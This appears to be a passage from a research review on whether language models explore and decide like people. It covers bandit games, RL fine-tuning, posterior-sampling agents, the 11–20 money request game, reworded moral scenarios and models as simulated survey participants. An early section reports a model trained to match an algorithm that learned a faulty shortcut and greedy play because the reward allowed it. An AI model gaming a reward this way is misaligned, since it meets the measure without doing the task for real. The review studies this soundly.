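| Untrained model | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Trained on payoffs | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Trained on worked examples | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching the algorithm | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| Upper confidence bound | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
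| Greedy algorithm | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |

The trained models chose the best option more often, but they also became greedier and sometimes abandoned that option permanently. Each row covers 64 games, so 9.4% is six games, and the difference from the algorithm's three could easily be due to chance. The untrained model passed over the option with the best record about a third of the time, so it was bound to come back to every option eventually. Its perfect result in the last column therefore doesn't show that it explored well.

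The model with the highest score had learned a faulty version of the algorithm. The correct uncertainty bonus is

0.5 × √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of the round and n is how often the player has chosen the option. The model's written reasoning nearly always used ln(n + 1) in place of ln t. For an option tried twice, the correct bonus grows from 0.54 in round 10 to 0.84 in round 300, so a neglected option eventually gets another chance. The model's version stays at 0.37 for as long as it ignores the option.

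The reward encouraged this error. Late in a game, the algorithm nearly always picks the option with the best record, so a model can match most of the algorithm's choices by being greedy.

Reinforcement learning led Gemma 2 to try more of the options and Qwen 2.5 to choose more greedily. These results may be compatible, because Gemma 2 began by trying too few options and Qwen 2.5 by switching too much. In both cases, training moved the model towards choices with higher rewards.

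The gains carried over to the longer games and to other kinds of payoff, but not always. A model that had seen worked examples only from games with payoffs of 0 or 1 made basic arithmetic errors when payoffs were negative.

Chen and colleagues' study had no human participants, but people in the drifting game chose the option with the best record much less often than the study's greediest trained model did. The games are too different to compare directly, but the training doesn't seem to have made that model more human-like.

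A different reward might discourage greedy choices. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) extends training over several attempts at the same task, so a failed attempt can still lead to reward if the model learns from it. The paper reports that this produced more varied play and more wins in Minesweeper than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The more varied play may not be directed exploration, since random choices also add variety.

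Ordinary reinforcement learning may also struggle to teach a strategy that a model never tries. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, had a model write a variety of plans during training and act on each one. Its success rate on the programming problems used for training reached 73%, compared with 64% for the best standard method. The starting model had solved only 69% of those problems at least once when given 2,048 attempts at each. Because the exploration takes place during training, the finished model may be no better at choosing what to observe.

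### Practice on many kinds of task

Tajwar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten kinds of task that require gathering information, including twenty questions, Battleship and a murder mystery. The model attempted each training task at least 20 times, and the researchers trained it to prefer its best attempt over a worse one. Its average success rate across the ten kinds rose by 47% relative to its original value.

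To see whether the skill carried over, they left one kind of task out of training and tested the model on it. In the bandit version, the model had 20 tries to find the best option and, as in the button game, was scored only on its final answer. Training on the other tasks raised its success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%. On Mastermind, a code-breaking game, it hardly improved.

This is the best evidence that practice in gathering information can help with an unfamiliar task. It doesn't show that a lack of practice caused the original weakness, because training can improve a skill whatever the reason it was poor. The success rate also doesn't show whether the model got better at sampling, inference or both. The researchers selected attempts only for success and made no comparison with people, so the training did not specifically encourage the model to become more human-like.

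### Carrying out posterior sampling step by step

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, left the model's training alone and divided an existing algorithm into jobs for three copies of a language model. The algorithm, posterior sampling, extends Thompson sampling to tasks with several steps:

1. The program starts with a written description of what is known about the task and how uncertain it is.
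2. The first copy reads the description and invents one specific possibility that fits it, such as a target word in the word game Wordle.
3. The second copy acts as if that possibility were true.
4. After the attempt, the third copy updates the description with the results, and the cycle begins again.

The models explore without being instructed to. This happens because the first copy generates different possibilities while much is still uncertain, and fewer as the evidence accumulates.

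On Krishnamurthy and colleagues' five-button game, GPT-4o with this method had lower regret over 100 rounds than standard Thompson sampling, but only when the first copy ran at a temperature of 1.2. At 1 or below, that copy too often suggested that the most successful button so far was the best, which made the play greedy.

The method also worked on tasks described in words, beating the other agent designs at finding a three-digit code among 720 possibilities and at Wordle. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger DeepSeek-R1 in the best of the other designs did not produce a significantly better result at Wordle.

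The method failed with GPT-4o in a game about swimming up a river, where each stroke upstream succeeds only 35% of the time and the large reward is at the far end. With o1-mini, a reasoning model, it matched the standard algorithm on a river with three positions. It failed again on a longer river because the model could not plan well when the results of its actions were uncertain.

Posterior sampling makes choices more random as total uncertainty grows, and people's choices change in the same way. But Arumugam and Griffiths did not compare the model's choices with people's, so their results show only that the model was more successful, not whether it chose more like people do.

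The method would also be a poor fit for the button game. In a two-round game with every button visible, a player who chose each button at random according to the posterior would succeed 41.2% of the time, compared with 39.8% for random presses and 44.0% for the best possible player. After one red from A, the player would press A again only 37.5% of the time, when they should always do so. Arumugam and Griffiths report early work on a method that weighs how much each choice would reveal, which might suit such games better.

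### Leaving the choice to a program

Ordinary software can also choose what to observe, as the Bayesian search did in Battleship, or narrow the options, as the list of untried candidates did in the protein task. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* applies this idea to groups of models that consult one another, with a program that picks each model's partner using a version of the upper confidence bound algorithm. The paper reports that this improved the groups' results and that the gains carried over to new benchmarks. Giving the models the same information and asking them to balance exploration and exploitation themselves often worked less well than picking partners at random.

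An instruction to explore helped in the three-option game with misleading names, but a model only had to try each option once in that game. Choosing among partners with noisy and changing results requires judging how much more evidence is worth collecting. When a program makes that judgement, the whole system performs better, but the model itself has not learned to choose better observations.

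## What similar behaviour does and does not show

When a language model makes the same choices as people, this does not by itself show that it decides as they do, or that it will keep choosing as they do in new situations. Neither conclusion implies the other, because a model that imitates people could keep matching their choices without deciding as they do, and a model could decide as people do in one kind of task but not in another.

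### From choices to the process behind them

Different processes can produce the same result, as they did when people and models got similar scores in the drifting bandit game and the button game.

A close match on one measure can also hide a difference on another. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared how five models and people judged a physician who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models' average ratings of the physician's character across these four cases correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of a group of 125 people. But the models rated a physician who reported the fraud as more motivated to help others than one who kept silent, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale. People saw no difference in this motive, but they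 rated the physician who reported as more hostile, which the models mostly did not do.

The usual reply is that a process that works differently should fail to match people on some task if researchers test enough varied ones. Suppose a human-like process would match people on every task, and another process would match them on half. Each independent match then doubles the odds in favour of the human-like process, so ten matches multiply them by 1,024.

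But matches are rarely independent. A language model trained on descriptions of all ten experiments could match people on every one for that reason alone, and the ten matches would be little stronger evidence than one. The calculation also compares the human-like process only with alternatives that someone has thought of. Fitted models have the same limitation, because a fit can pick the best of several rules even when the player follows none of them.

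Shared mistakes are usually better evidence of a shared process than shared successes, since there are more ways to be wrong than right. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. When GPT-4 estimated the probability of the same event several times, its estimates varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do. But this similarity could arise without a shared process, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which leaves estimates near either end less room to vary.

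### Three levels of explanation

Ku and colleagues use a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed that a system that processes information needs explaining at three levels. The last column applies these levels to gambles.

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what is the ideal solution? | Does the player maximise expected value? |
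| Algorithmic | What steps and representations does it use? | Does the player multiply payoffs by probabilities, or look only at the worst outcome? |
| Implementation | What physically carries out those steps? | Which brain cells or network units do the work? |

Similar choices are evidence mainly about the first level, because two players may both maximise expected value, one by calculating it and the other by remembering a similar gamble. Patterns of error can reveal something about the second level, and psychologists used them to study the mind before they could observe the brain. Studying the third level requires looking inside the system.

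The framework also helps predict where models and people will differ. Because language models first learn to predict text, they should be better at producing common answers than rare ones, even when frequency shouldn't matter. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, a gap that people who can count to 30 don't show. The reason is presumably that people write the number 30 more often.

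Researchers should interpret a model's failure to match human behaviour as cautiously as they interpret a match. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the behaviour in a particular test. A model that fails to behave like people under one prompt might succeed under another.

### Asking for 11 to 20 shekels

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, used a two-player game to test whether models still behave like people in less familiar tasks. Each player asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20.

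Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed the game to count how many of these steps people take, and tested it on economics students in Tel Aviv. They also tried two variants. In one, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. In the other, every request below 20 pays 17 shekels before any bonus, so going lower costs nothing extra.

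| Player | 11–16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, basic game | 20% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| Students, bonus for 20 against 11 | 7% | 10% | 22% | 47% | 13% |
| Students, no extra cost for going lower | 16% | 9% | 21% | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-4, all three versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-4 requested 19 in all 1,000 sessions of the basic game. This was neither the typical human request nor the most profitable one. Against these students, requesting 19 would have earned 20.2 shekels on average, while requesting 17 would have earned 23.0.

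The variants show that a single test can mislead. The most common human answer in both was 19, and so was GPT-4's, but GPT-4 gave that answer regardless of the rules. A researcher who ran only one variant and compared the most common answers would have found a perfect match.

The other seven models didn't match the students either. Claude 3 Opus nearly always answered 19 and Claude 3 Sonnet 20, while GPT-3.5's answers were more spread out than people's. Translating the rules into Chinese made GPT-4 answer 20 almost every time. Gao and colleagues also collected answers from 143 Americans. Giving the models each person's age, income, religion and other details did not make the models' answers more human-like.

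Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the 108 students' choices in the basic game produced a distribution of choices that the researchers could not tell apart from the students'. But a model can do this by copying the examples, so the result doesn't show how it would play any other game. Centaur's answers were varied but still differed from the students'.

Models had looked more human in an older game, in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, possibly because they had memorised it. When Gao and colleagues asked for the rules of that game, the models gave them correctly 75 to 100% of the time, but they could almost never give the rules of the 11–20 game.

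Even a person's choice in this game doesn't fully reveal the reasoning behind it. A student might ask for 17 after three steps of reasoning or as a guess. Arad and Rubinstein therefore asked for written explanations, and 77% of the students who chose 17 described reasoning in steps. A model's explanation is weaker evidence. For example, GPT-4 said it chose 19 to avoid losses, but it did not ask for less in the version where doing so cost nothing extra.

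### Thirty reworded actions

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) examined moral judgements instead of choices under uncertainty. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's. Schröder and colleagues took 30 scenarios from that study and changed the meaning of each by altering a few words or letters. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions.

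| Action, with the change | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → +1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.9 → +0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.6 → −1.4 | +3.9 → +3.8 |

On the original wording, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the new wording, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's average rating of a scenario moved by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur. Centaur is a version of Llama trained on human choices, and that training hardly increased its sensitivity to the changes.

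Schröder and colleagues explain this as a limit on models' ability to generalise to cases outside their training data. A model should respond well to text that resembles its training data, but it may not respond well to a familiar-looking sentence with a new meaning. A model is useful as a stand-in for people only if it behaves like them in new experiments, because researchers already know the results of the old ones.

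The experiment supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. GPT-4o mini's rating rose by 2.4 points when rats replaced the cats, so the model did not respond to wording alone. Llama's and Centaur's ratings of the two versions were not significantly more alike than people's, although in another test the changes affected these models and people differently. Some scenarios were deliberately strange, such as shutting a lift door on an elderly mosquito. The instructions warned that odd words were not errors, but a model might still have read "shave" as a misprint for "shame". All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

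### The case for models as stand-ins

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists several arguments that researchers make for using language models as simulated participants. Models could stand in for groups that are hard to recruit, such as elites and small minorities, and even for people in the past. They also don't tire of long questionnaires.

The defenders can also cite *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which used 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as various Americans would, then compared its answers across conditions to predict 469 effects. GPT-4 can't have memorised the results of the many studies that came out after its training data ended. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, but Steve Bickley, an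 economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that they were about twice as large. The predictions are therefore more useful for choosing which message to test than for estimating how many people it will persuade.

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, respond to Gao and colleagues' result. With no special instructions, GPT-4o also asked for 19 shekels 87% of the time in their study. They then wrote ten descriptions of a player, most of which stated how many steps ahead the player thinks, and found the mixture that best reproduced the students' choices in the basic game. Nearly half the weight in that mixture went to a player who thinks one to three steps ahead.

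To see whether this mixture worked in other games, they generated 883,320 with different rules, picked 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the mixture gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as the standard solution in game theory, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy.

Manning and Horton also tried mixtures of historical figures and of personality types. These sometimes matched people's choices in one version of the 11–20 game but not in others. So a good fit to one game is poor evidence of a good fit to another, unless the instructions capture something that drives people's choices in both. In this case the researchers supplied the theory of how people reason, so their result shows that GPT-4o can apply such a theory to new games, not that it reasons this way without being instructed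 to.

Fine-tuning may also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual answers from 210 experiments and reported a 36% better match with people's answers in studies the models had not seen.

Critics argue that if researchers must check every simulation against real people, they might as well study people directly. One answer is to use both. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) describe statistical methods for combining model predictions with human data, and work out when this makes estimates more precise. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) recommends cautious use in pilot studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than pursuing a false one. Although the paper supports simulations,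 it lists "alienness", meaning results that look accurate but come from a non-human process, as one of the problems still to solve.

Simulations are least convincing for studying how people differ. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports for the Pew Research Center that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. This weakens the argument for using simulations to study small minorities.

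### Acting like people and serving them

Behavioural alignment and compliance with human values can each occur without the other, as one example shows. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley notes that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose the most harmful ones from a list.

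The model would predict human reactions accurately if it chose the posts, but it would also help to harm people. If it refused to write them, it would follow its developers' values but behave unlike the many people who do write them.

Training for good values may make a model less human-like. Gao and colleagues argue that training on human feedback makes models fairer and more cooperative than people are. Their own game provides little evidence for this. Claude 3 Opus gave fairness as a reason for asking for 20 shekels, but asked for 20 in only about 1% of sessions. The results on Psych-201 are better evidence that post-training makes models less human-like, though they don't show that training in values is the cause.

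### When human-likeness is wanted

Binz and colleagues suggest several uses for a model that reproduces human errors. Trainee psychiatrists could practise on simulated patients, teachers could plan lessons around simulated students, and governments could try out policies on simulated citizens. A teacher couldn't find out which explanation works best from a simulated student who never makes mistakes.

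A model that advises people should not make the same mistakes they do. A simulated participant should overvalue a 5% chance of winning $100, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, but an adviser should point out that the chance is worth $5 on average. The adviser still needs to know accurately how people err, so that it can recognise when a client is likely to misjudge the odds. It should also respect preferences that aren't errors, such as a client's wish to avoid large losses.

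One argument for making advisers human-like is that it would make them more predictable. People have a lifetime of practice in anticipating one another, so they might know when to double-check a system that makes familiar mistakes. But a model can be predictable without being human-like, since anyone with a calculator can predict one that always maximises expected value. Being human-like also doesn't guarantee predictability, because individual people can be hard to predict, and some measures of how a person explores change a good deal within six weeks.

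A model that behaves like people only in some ways can mislead users more than one that behaves nothing like people. For example, someone who had seen GPT-4 count 30 letters correctly would reasonably have trusted it to count 29, because that inference works for people, but it was not reliable for GPT-4.

People can also trust a system too much because it seems human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* reports that current models can pass for a person in a short conversation, and warns that relying on such systems could let whoever controls them influence users' opinions and behaviour. A system can pass for a person in conversation without making decisions like one, so seeming human is a poor reason to expect human judgement when the system recommends a treatment or an investment.
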